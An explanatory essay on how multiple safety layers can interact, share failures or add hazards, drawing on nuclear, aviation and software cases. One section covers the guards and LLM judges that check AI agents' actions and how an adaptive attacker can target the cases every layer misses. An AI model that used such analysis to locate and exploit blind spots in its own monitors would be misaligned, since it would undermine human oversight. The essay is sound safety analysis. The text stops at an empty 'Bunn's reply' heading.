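# When safety layers interact: how added safeguards can create new failures

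## Safety layers and what it means for them to interact

A safety layer, or safeguard, is any measure meant to prevent a harm or to stop it once it has begun, such as a smoke alarm or a second signature on a large payment. Several layers used together form a stack. Nuclear engineers, hospitals and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build stacks because no single layer works every time. An extra layer usually lowers the risk, but not always. Two layers can fail on the same occasion, one can stop another from working, and a safeguard can even cause an accident itself.

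Antivirus software is a small example. Either of two programs will protect a computer if it runs alone, but Broadcom, which sells the Symantec antivirus programs, tells customers to run only one at a time because two can cause program conflicts, false virus alerts and lowered protection. Developers design these programs to interrupt the actions of other programs, which can include a rival scanner. When one scanner updates itself, the other may flag the update as malicious and try to block it, as the computer maker ASUS explains in *The Impact of Installing Multiple Antivirus Programs on the System*. A scanner that cannot update then works from an old list of viruses. Broadcom has a commercial reason to discourage the use of a competitor's product, but ASUS gives the same advice.

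### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

Engineers call the deliberate use of several safety layers defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels for nuclear plants. The first is careful design and construction, which should prevent abnormal operation. The second is control systems that detect and correct abnormal operation if it occurs anyway. The third is safety systems for the accidents that the designers foresaw, the fourth is measures to limit a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. A failure at one level, or even at several, should not spread to the next, and the IAEA calls the independence of the levels "a key element" in achieving this.

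Safety layers have to be deliberately designed to be independent. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it, so designers place duplicate safety systems in separate parts of the plant. For some events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels may not be feasible. In those cases the IAEA calls for extra precautions: better materials, regular inspection and wider margins.

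In the best-known picture of defence in depth, the psychologist James Reason compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, 2000). Every slice has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and harm follows only when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Some holes come from active failures (slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system). Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a bad design decision, which may lie dormant for years. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the model developed over about ten years and owed much to John Wreathall's direct influence.

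The Swiss cheese picture is easy to remember, but it leaves out ways that failures in different layers can be connected. A single latent condition can open holes in several slices. For example, a hospital ward that is short of nurses has fewer people to check the dose and fewer to notice the patient's reaction. The picture also shows the slices as separate, so it cannot represent a layer that widens the hole in the one next to it.

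A miss is a harmful event that a layer should have stopped but did not. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful events. If they are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, the second layer misses 10% of the 10% that got past the first, so the pair misses 1%. In general, the miss rate of a stack of independent layers is the product of their individual miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this as the claim behind all layering, and objects that everyone recommends layers while "nobody says what a layer is worth".

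How much protection the layers provide together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If the techniques always fail at the same time, that probability stays at 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing. Total failure is a billion times more likely in the second case, even though each technique is equally reliable on its own in both.

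### Measuring an interaction

Two layers interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Checking for an interaction requires four numbers. For the antivirus case, we can use invented figures for the share of computers that catch a virus in a year.

| | Without scanner B | With scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Without scanner A | 20% | 10% |
| With scanner A | 10% | 12% |

Scanner B lowers the risk by 10 percentage points on a computer without A but raises it by 2 points on a computer with A. The difference between these two effects, 12 points, is called the difference of differences. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) write it as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where p is the risk, the first digit is 1 if A is present, and the second is 1 if B is present. Here that is 12 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 12. A result of zero would mean that B changes the risk by the same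 number of points with or without A.

Another way to compare risks is to divide them. Scanner B multiplies the risk by 0.5 on a computer without A and by 1.2 on a computer with A. Dividing 1.2 by 0.5 gives 2.4, where 1 would mean no interaction. The two methods agree for the table above, but changing the last cell can make them disagree.

| Risk with both scanners | Difference of differences | Ratio measure | What B does where A already runs |
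|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | +12 points | 2.4 | raises the risk from 10% to 12% |
| 10% | +10 points | 2.0 | nothing |
| 5% | +5 points | 1.0 | halves the risk |
| 2% | +2 points | 0.4 | cuts the risk by four fifths |

The 5% row illustrates the multiplication argument. Each scanner independently stops half the infections, so the ratio measure shows no interaction. Subtraction does show one, because B prevents 10 percentage points of risk alone but only 5 when A is present. In the 2% row, the two measures give opposite results. With A present, B removes a larger fraction of the risk (80% rather than 50%) but a smaller amount (8 points rather than 10). An analyst could therefore truthfully report either that the scanners reinforce each other or that they interfere with each other, depending on the measure.

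Such reversals happen with real data. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3 percentage points, but on the ratio scale it is only 0.78 times their product. They also point out that if two factors each have an effect, they must interact on at least one scale, so we learn very little from being told only that two layers interact.

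Whether to compare risks by subtraction or division depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses cure three extra people in the first and six in the second. Subtraction shows how many harms a safeguard prevents, which is what someone paying for it needs to know. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes 2007 reporting guidelines that describe a consensus for subtraction in public-health and clinical decisions. Division is still the right way to test whether the layers' effects multiply. Publishing all four risks lets readers do both calculations. The most serious claim, that two layers are worse than one, requires only that the risk with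 both be higher than the risk with the better layer alone.

### Side effects and shared failures

A side effect is a change that one layer causes by itself in a risk it wasn't meant to address. It appears even before a second layer is added, whereas an interaction appears only when both layers are present.

An increase in false alarms can look like an interaction between layers when it is almost entirely their separate side effects added together. A false alarm is a harmless event that a layer stops or flags, and a stack tends to produce more of them as it grows. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) explains that this happens because any one layer can raise a false alarm, while a harmful event gets through only if every layer misses it. If each of two independent scanners wrongly flags 10% of harmless files, the pair flags 19%, which is the sum of their separate rates minus the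 1% of files that both flag. The alert that scanner A raises over scanner B's update, however, does come from an interaction, because it cannot occur without B.

It is harder to distinguish an interaction from a shared failure, in which two layers miss the same event more often than independent layers would. For example, two scanners might use the same list of known viruses. Each alone halves the risk to 10%, and together they still leave it at 10%, because whatever gets past one gets past the other. In the table, B then adds no protection where A already runs, and the ratio measure is 2, even though neither scanner affects how the other works. But the same 10% could also occur if the scanners used quite different lists and one kept blocking the other's work.

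A test on individual viruses can distinguish these explanations, which the four risks cannot do. The tester runs each scanner alone on the same collection, records what it misses, and then runs them together. If the pair misses only the viruses that both missed separately, the failure is shared. If the pair lets through a virus that one scanner stopped alone, one layer has changed how the other works. Yang notes that when each layer's individual misses stay the same, their joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the most accurate layer. Shared failure alone can therefore make a second layer worthless, but it cannot produce the 12% in the first table.

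Interaction between layers can also improve safety. At nuclear sites, physical barriers detect or delay intruders, but both functions depend on someone responding, as Gregoire explains in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*. A fence that delays an intruder by ten minutes does little good unless guards can arrive in that time. Such layers are far from independent, and removing one would reduce safety by more than its separate record suggests.

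### Six mechanisms

Two of the mechanisms that defeat safeguards need at least two layers. In a *shared failure*, two layers miss the same event more often than independent layers would. For example, a flood could start a reactor accident and also disable the emergency pumps. In *interference*, one layer undoes what another achieved or stops it from working, as when the scanner blocks another layer's update.

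A single layer can produce the other four. An *added hazard* is a way a safeguard can itself start or worsen an accident. *Safety paradoxes and safety culture* (Reason, 2000) lists four paradoxes of safety, one of which is that defences can cause the catastrophic breakdown of the system they protect. *Masking* means that one layer hides a sign that people or another layer rely on. *Effects that Defeat Risk Reducing Measures* (Busby and Hughes, 2003) warns that several levels of protection can obscure a gradual failure, so that routine breaches of procedure go uncorrected while the chance of an accident rises. *Compensation* means that people take more risk, or less care, because a safeguard is there. In a drilling case from the same paper, an operator reasoned that an automatic cut-off made it safe to walk away from a filling operation, although the designer had intended the device only for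 moments of forgetfulness. *Selection* means that a safeguard stops some threats, which lets the ones that survive it become more common. An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves the resistant ones room to multiply.

A second layer can still be involved in any of these four. Household disinfectants are an example for the added hazard. Bleach fumes can injure a person on their own, and bleach mixed with vinegar can give off a toxic gas. In 2020 CDC, the US public-health agency, described a woman who had heard on the news that she should clean her groceries and soaked them in a sink of diluted bleach, vinegar and hot water. She noticed a smell of chlorine, began to cough and wheeze, and went to hospital by ambulance. According to The Washington Times (2020), only 35% of respondents in a CDC survey said that people should not mix bleach and vinegar.

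### The layers around an AI model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in response to its input. Developers then give it safety training, which makes it more likely to decline harmful requests. Dung and Mai describe one common method, in which people judge the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those judgments, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that the second program scores highly. A false refusal occurs when the model, after safety training, declines a harmless request.

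Safety training, however thorough, is only one layer. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a safety-trained model to a doughnut that some practitioners mistake for a whole stack of Swiss cheese. In this comparison, training may shrink the hole, but no known method is guaranteed to close it. Developers therefore add guards, which are filters, rule sets or other AI models that check what goes into or comes out of the first model. A judge is a guard that uses an AI model to read a proposed text or action and give a verdict. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that developers layer safeguards in this way because each technique has limits, and illustrates the approach with a Swiss cheese diagram.

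Guards matter most for agents, which are AI models that act through tools, such as by running commands on a computer. Yang points out that an agent can delete a company's live database in a single step. A common stack checks each action before it happens, first with fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of the command, then with one or more language models acting as judges, and sometimes with a human reviewer. In Yang's collection of test actions, the rules miss 13.4% of the actions that should be blocked, and one judge misses 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives a prediction that the two together will miss about 1.4%. This assumes that the judge is no more likely to miss an action when the rules have also missed it. The same assumption is more doubtful between two judges, since both are language models and may well have learned from similar text.

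Layers in AI systems can also help one another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined two safeguards: removing dangerous material from a model's training text, and later applying a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. Models with both safeguards were more resistant to some attacks than models with only the first.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can work out in theory what follows if layers are independent or share a weakness, but they need evidence to tell which is true of particular layers. Clinical and population studies compare people with and without a measure, though outside a randomised trial the two groups may differ in other ways. In an experiment on an AI model, researchers can send the same requests through all four combinations of two layers to see how the layers interact on those requests. Incident reports and developers'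 figures come from real use, but the developer often chooses what to publish. Accident investigations give the most detail about how a single event unfolded, but the least about how often such events occur. Busby and Hughes read 50 reports of drilling accidents, identified 116 barriers and could infer what had undermined 112 of them. They warn of bias in such reports and add that barriers work more often than not, but their sample leaves out the days when a barrier prevented an accident. Reason makes the same point about safety in general, calling reliability "a dynamic non-event" because successful outcomes rarely attract attention. The operator who walked away from the filling operation shows that compensation can happen, but to learn whether the automatic cut-off does more good than harm, someone would have to count the fillings that ended safely with and without it.

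## The arithmetic of adding one more layer

If two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful events, multiplying their miss rates shows that together they miss 1%. Real layers are seldom exactly independent, and an extra term in the formula shows how much this changes the combined miss rate.

Let X₁ equal 1 when the first layer misses an event and 0 when it stops the event, and define X₂ the same way for the second layer. Over many events, the averages of X₁ and X₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so

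joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

For two layers that each miss 10% of events, the square root is 0.09. Together they miss 1% of events at ρ = 0, about 4.9% at ρ = 0.43 and 10% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.43, adding the second layer roughly halves the risk, whereas an independent one would cut it to a tenth. A slightly negative ρ would bring the joint miss rate below 1%, because each layer would tend to catch what the other misses.

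Small correlations matter more when the layers are good. If two layers each miss 10% of events, they jointly miss 1.9% at ρ = 0.1, about twice the 1% they would miss if they were independent. If each misses only 0.1%, they would jointly miss one event in a million if independent, but about a hundred times as many at ρ = 0.1.

### Common causes and the beta factor

In June 1982, volcanic ash shut down all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them after the aircraft had descended out of the ash cloud. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that before that flight, the industry thought a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

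When one cause disables several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. The model dates from 1974, when the nuclear industry needed it for reactor safety studies. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures have causes that disable every layer at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each layer fails with probability q, the probability that all n layers fail is about βq + ((1−β)q)ⁿ.

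If q = 10% and β = 10%, two layers miss about 1.8% of events, three miss 1.07% and four miss 1.01%, whereas independent layers would miss 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The term βq doesn't depend on n, so adding similar layers can't bring the miss rate below 1%.

The floor exists partly because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component, whereas a real one may disable only two out of four. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the model. It reports that the original works well for pairs of components but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with more backups. Some later versions use separate parameters for different levels of common-cause failure. The value of β is also uncertain. Analysts estimate it from past failure records or ask experts to score factors such as how similar the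 components are and how far apart they are, and all 20 versions need some expert judgement.

### Uneven difficulty

Layers can also fail together without any common cause. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for programs that different people write separately from the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all such programs that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is therefore the average of θ², while the independence assumption predicts the square of the average of θ. The difference is the variance of θ. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if practically every input is equally hard, with the same θ.

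Suppose half of harmful cases are easy and half are hard. Each safety layer catches every easy case and misses 20% of the hard ones, so it misses 10% overall. The layers don't influence each other, so two layers both miss 4% of hard cases, which is 2% of all harmful cases. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1%, which is too low because any case the first layer misses is hard, and the second layer's chance of missing it is therefore 20% instead of 10%.

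In every row below, each layer alone misses 10% of all cases, and no layer ever misses an easy case.

| Share of cases that are hard | Chance that a layer misses a hard case | Two layers miss | Three layers miss | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Half | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| A fifth | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.44 |
| A tenth | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The correlation between two layers doesn't determine how much a third will add. If every layer misses the same 4.7% of cases and has a 5.6% chance of missing any other, each layer again misses 10% and each pair 5%, so ρ is 0.44, as in the third row. But a third layer lowers the joint miss rate only from 5% to 4.7%, whereas in the third row it halved that rate. Eckhardt and Lee had a similar reason for doubting that a single correlation coefficient could describe redundant software. They thought the chance of failing together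 was likely to vary from input to input.

Their own calculations concern programs that vote, with the majority answer used as the output. They assumed a spread of difficulty across inputs in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five programs then failed about a hundred times less often than one, whereas if failures were independent they would have failed more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, compared with five under independence. They chose this spread because it seemed reasonable, and said they had no data to estimate it from.

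With majority voting, adding programs can make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get some input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to get it wrong too. In one of the invented examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs. When any one layer can stop an event, shared failure can at worst make an extra layer useless.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed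 faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked with special care.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on fewer than 130. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one joint failure would be expected. Using the two programs as layers in a stack would have been no better than using the Virginia program alone.

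About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and most of these were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later modelled a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

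Supporters of the method disputed the result, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had not followed a prescribed process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They thought a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

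In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. They could find no published test of independence from the UCLA experiment. Their programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. Later, a NASA-led team that included Kelly tested 20 programs developed at four universities by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result weakens the claim that casual programming fully explains Knight and Leveson's results.

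Joseph's objection to the scoring is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of programs failed, even if the wrong answers differed and a voter could have noticed the disagreement. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but some systems have a safe fallback. Their own first paper describes Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree.

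Extra versions still improved reliability in the experiment. A majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program, though independent failures would have given about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the independence assumption was false for this problem, and the programs were short, with no more than about a thousand lines each. The question has become practical again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification.

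### When a layer can cause an accident

So far, an extra layer could at worst have no effect. That changes if the layer can itself cause an accident. Downer points out that an extra aircraft engine also requires equipment to detect when the engine fails, cut the fuel and adjust the rudder, and that any of this equipment might fail and cause an accident.

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in a given year with probability h, each of n independent layers misses it with probability p, and each layer causes an accident of its own with probability c. For small probabilities, the total yearly risk is about h·pⁿ + n·c. Each added layer reduces the first term and increases the second.

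Another layer reduces the first term by h·pⁿ − h·pⁿ⁺¹, which equals h·pⁿ·(1−p), and raises the second by c. Layer n+1 therefore helps only if

h·pⁿ·(1−p) > c.

With h = 0.1, p = 0.1 and c = 0.001, the second layer removes 0.9 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1, so it is well worth having. The third removes 0.09 points and adds 0.1, so it slightly increases the total risk. To be worthwhile, each further layer would have to be ten times less likely to cause an accident than the one before it.

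The next table gives the total yearly risk for independent layers, then for the two patterns of difficulty that had the same correlation, 0.44.

| Layers | Independent | A fifth of cases hard, each missed half the time | Every layer misses the same 4.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.31% | 0.55% | 0.77% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.56% | 0.97% |

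The best number of layers is two in the first column, four in the second and two in the third. Shared failure raises the risk in the last two columns, but it doesn't always lower the best number of layers. When hard cases still have an even chance of being caught, a third and a fourth layer prevent more accidents than they would if the layers were independent. When every layer misses the same cases, extra layers add little except their own hazard. The calculation also treats all accidents as equally bad. If an accident that a layer causes does only a tenth as much damage as other accidents, c should count for a tenth as much.

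In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan uses aircraft engines to illustrate the same kind of optimum. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. Suppose also that each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, and that one working engine is enough. The chance of losing all power is then 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two and about 1.2% with three. Sagan reports that Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

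Sagan's 40% is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one failure in a thousand spread to the other engines, three engines would be safer than two, with a chance of total power loss of about 0.003% compared with 0.012%. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes such cascading failures from failures with a common external cause, because the two need different mathematics. Adding an engine barely changes the risk from an external cause such as an ash cloud, but it adds one more engine that could catch fire and disable the others.

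### How false alarms add up

Each added layer produces its own false alarms, as with the two virus scanners. If each of seven independent layers stops 1% of harmless cases, the probability that a harmless case passes all seven is 0.99⁷, or 93.2%, so the stack stops about 6.8% of harmless cases.

When harmful requests are rare, extra layers can add many more false alarms than correct catches. Suppose that 100 requests out of 100,000 are harmful, and that each layer misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. One layer catches 90 harmful requests and stops about 1,000 harmless ones. Seven independent layers catch practically all 100 and stop about 6,800 harmless ones. The six extra layers therefore catch ten more harmful requests and add about 5,800 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the requests concern weapons, but not if they concern rude jokes.

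Correlation between layers increases shared misses but reduces total false alarms. If all seven layers flag the same harmless cases, the total false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Making layers as different as possible to reduce shared misses may therefore also increase false alarms.

Voting is another way to trade one type of error for the other. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones. If any one layer can stop a case, the stack misses 0.1% of the harmful cases and stops 3% of the harmless ones. If at least two must flag a case to stop it, the stack stops only 0.03% of the harmless cases but misses 2.8% of the harmful ones.

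### Unknown values and adaptive opponents

These formulas don't give the values of ρ and c, which have to be measured. For layers that miss fairly often, testers can measure ρ by running both layers on the same cases and counting the joint misses, as researchers have done for AI guards. This isn't feasible for very reliable systems, which would need too much testing. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests corresponded to about twenty years of operation. Downer reports that US aviation regulators require safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Engineers calculate such figures by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, which assumes that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that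 experiments cannot justify that assumption for separately written programs at such high levels of reliability.

The added hazard c is just as hard to estimate. If a layer has run for 100 years without causing an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on c is still 3% a year. In the example above, a second layer was worth adding only if c was below 0.9%, so even a century without accidents could not show that c was low enough.

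Miss rates and correlations also depend on the mix of cases. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a distribution that doesn't change, which may be reasonable for radar echoes or worn bearings. An attacker, however, can look for the cases that the layers find hard and send only those. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and each of two layers independently misses half of the hard cases and none of the others. Together they miss 5% of the ordinary mix, but an attacker who has learned to recognise the hard cases gets through 25% of the time. If every layer misses the same cases, an attacker who finds them gets through every time.

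## The argument that added safeguards can cause accidents, and the replies

The previous section's calculation gave every layer the same small chance of causing an accident, however many layers were already in place. But if each new layer has more things to interact with, that chance should grow with the number of layers. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Normal Accidents*, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

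### Perrow's argument

Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach when a professor is ill, as Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* Railways are tightly coupled, but their parts interact in a fairly predictable order. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expected small failures in such plants to combine and spread before anyone understood them, and he called the results normal accidents because he thought them inevitable.

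His argument against adding safeguards has three premises:

1. A safeguard adds parts to a system, and links between parts.
2. Possible interactions multiply faster than parts do, so people soon cannot foresee them all.
3. In a tightly coupled system, an unforeseen interaction spreads before anyone has time to correct it.

Perrow concluded that extra safeguards make accidents in such systems more likely, and that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious.

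Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find much of this persuasive but object that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy (backup parts and duplicate checks). Many other safety measures add no parts, and some make a system simpler. A factory can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, and a designer can choose plugs that fit only the right socket. Dulac and his colleagues also recommend removing unnecessary complexity, and they rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe.

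The premise that possible interactions grow faster than the number of parts is correct. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. If larger groups can interact too, ten parts can form about a thousand groups and twenty can form over a million. But most parts of a real system never affect one another, and designers can limit how many do. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and restricts how controllers hand an aircraft from one sector to the next. Protection also doesn't always require foreseeing the cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes the ship sink.

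Designers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. This spacing is a safeguard that loosens the coupling, but it also means fewer aircraft can use the same airspace. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but that engineers often choose tight coupling because it allows more functions and greater efficiency.

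Even if true, the three premises do not show that a safeguard does more harm than good. Perrow could point to real cases, such as the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant. But a safeguard that causes one accident a century and prevents one a decade is still worth having. Calling an accident "inevitable" means only that it will happen if the system runs long enough, which is true of any risk that never falls to zero.

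### Organisations with few accidents

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples were two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the low number of accidents to four features: agreement that safety and performance are both top priorities, training that lets people on the spot act within a clear chain of command, learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

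These cases show that an organisation can have a great deal of redundancy and still have few accidents. Showing that the redundancy prevented accidents would require a comparison with similar organisations that have less of it.

Dulac and colleagues, critics of this school, doubt that the cases count against Perrow, because air traffic control is loosely coupled by design and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is the opposite of interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. They also criticise a definition by Roberts, which counts the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not, because almost any organisation still in business would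 meet it.

This defence of Perrow could become circular. If we can call a system loosely coupled whenever it turns out to be safe, no safety record could contradict him. A fair test would rate a system's complexity and coupling before looking at its accidents. Dulac and colleagues do offer some reasons that don't depend on the safety record, such as the sector boundaries.

### Faults that accumulate unseen

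An organisation can also have a good record while some of its safeguards are broken. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, described this as a fallacy in defence in depth. People are very reliable when they see their mistakes at once, as drivers do in the Paris rush hour. In a plant with several defences, disabling one usually changes nothing the staff can see, because the others still work. This is a form of masking, and it can leave the fault in place until other faults occur as well.

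How long faults last strongly affects how often two safeguards are out of action together. Suppose that two independent safeguards each work for ten years on average before breaking. If staff find and repair every fault after a month, each safeguard is out of action about 0.8% of the time, and both are out together about 0.007% of the time. If faults last a year, those figures rise to about 9% and 0.8%. The plant then has no working safeguard for about 120 times as long, although each fault lasts only twelve times as long.

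In this calculation, halving the number of faults would help about as much as halving their duration. Rasmussen preferred to shorten faults because he thought some errors are unavoidable. In his view, people will always modify procedures as they learn, and managers neither can nor should prevent it. He proposed giving staff visible indicators of how much safety margin remains. He also warned that a successful safety programme has no visible results, which makes it an early target for cuts when money is short.

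Economic pressure can make the faults in different layers less independent. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that workers look for easier methods and managers for cheaper ones, and that each saving seems harmless while the other defences hold. Whether one shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts other people have taken, often in another department. He traced this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and saw a similar drift in the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Because these cases are all accidents, we can't learn from them how many organisations under the same pressure maintained their defences.

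Rasmussen also expected people to use up an added safety margin by working closer to the limit. Safety then depends on how easily they can recover after crossing the limit. If the new design makes loss of control more sudden, the system can end up less safe than before.

### Accidents in which every part works

Rasmussen was concerned with broken or neglected safeguards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Dulac's co-authors, argues that an accident can happen even when no part is broken. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. A second computer with the same instructions would also have shut them off.

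Leveson and her co-authors therefore distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, so the same part can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. For example, each of the two virus scanners correctly interrupts suspicious behaviour, but together they block an update. Testing either scanner alone would not reveal the problem.

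One could reply that the specification was wrong, which is also a failure. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what engineers should do. Backups protect against parts that break at random, but they do little when two correct designs conflict. Dulac and colleagues also point out that adding a barrier between two steps of an accident creates a new sequence in which the barrier fails too.

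### Sagan's case against more guards

When the layers are people, they can react to one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes three ways extra guards could reduce security.

One way an added safeguard can cause an accident is by introducing a common-mode failure, a single fault that defeats all the layers. For example, an added guard might secretly work for the attackers and betray the whole force. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is about 5% among five guards and 18% among twenty.

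Added safeguards can also cause accidents through social shirking, in which each guard takes less care because others are on duty. Psychologists have documented a similar "bystander effect" in emergencies. People may also conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody else seems worried.

The remaining way added safeguards can cause accidents, in Sagan's account, is overcompensation. Managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, and the extra danger may outweigh the extra protection. Shirking is also a form of compensation, but by the guards rather than the people they protect.

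### Bunn's reply

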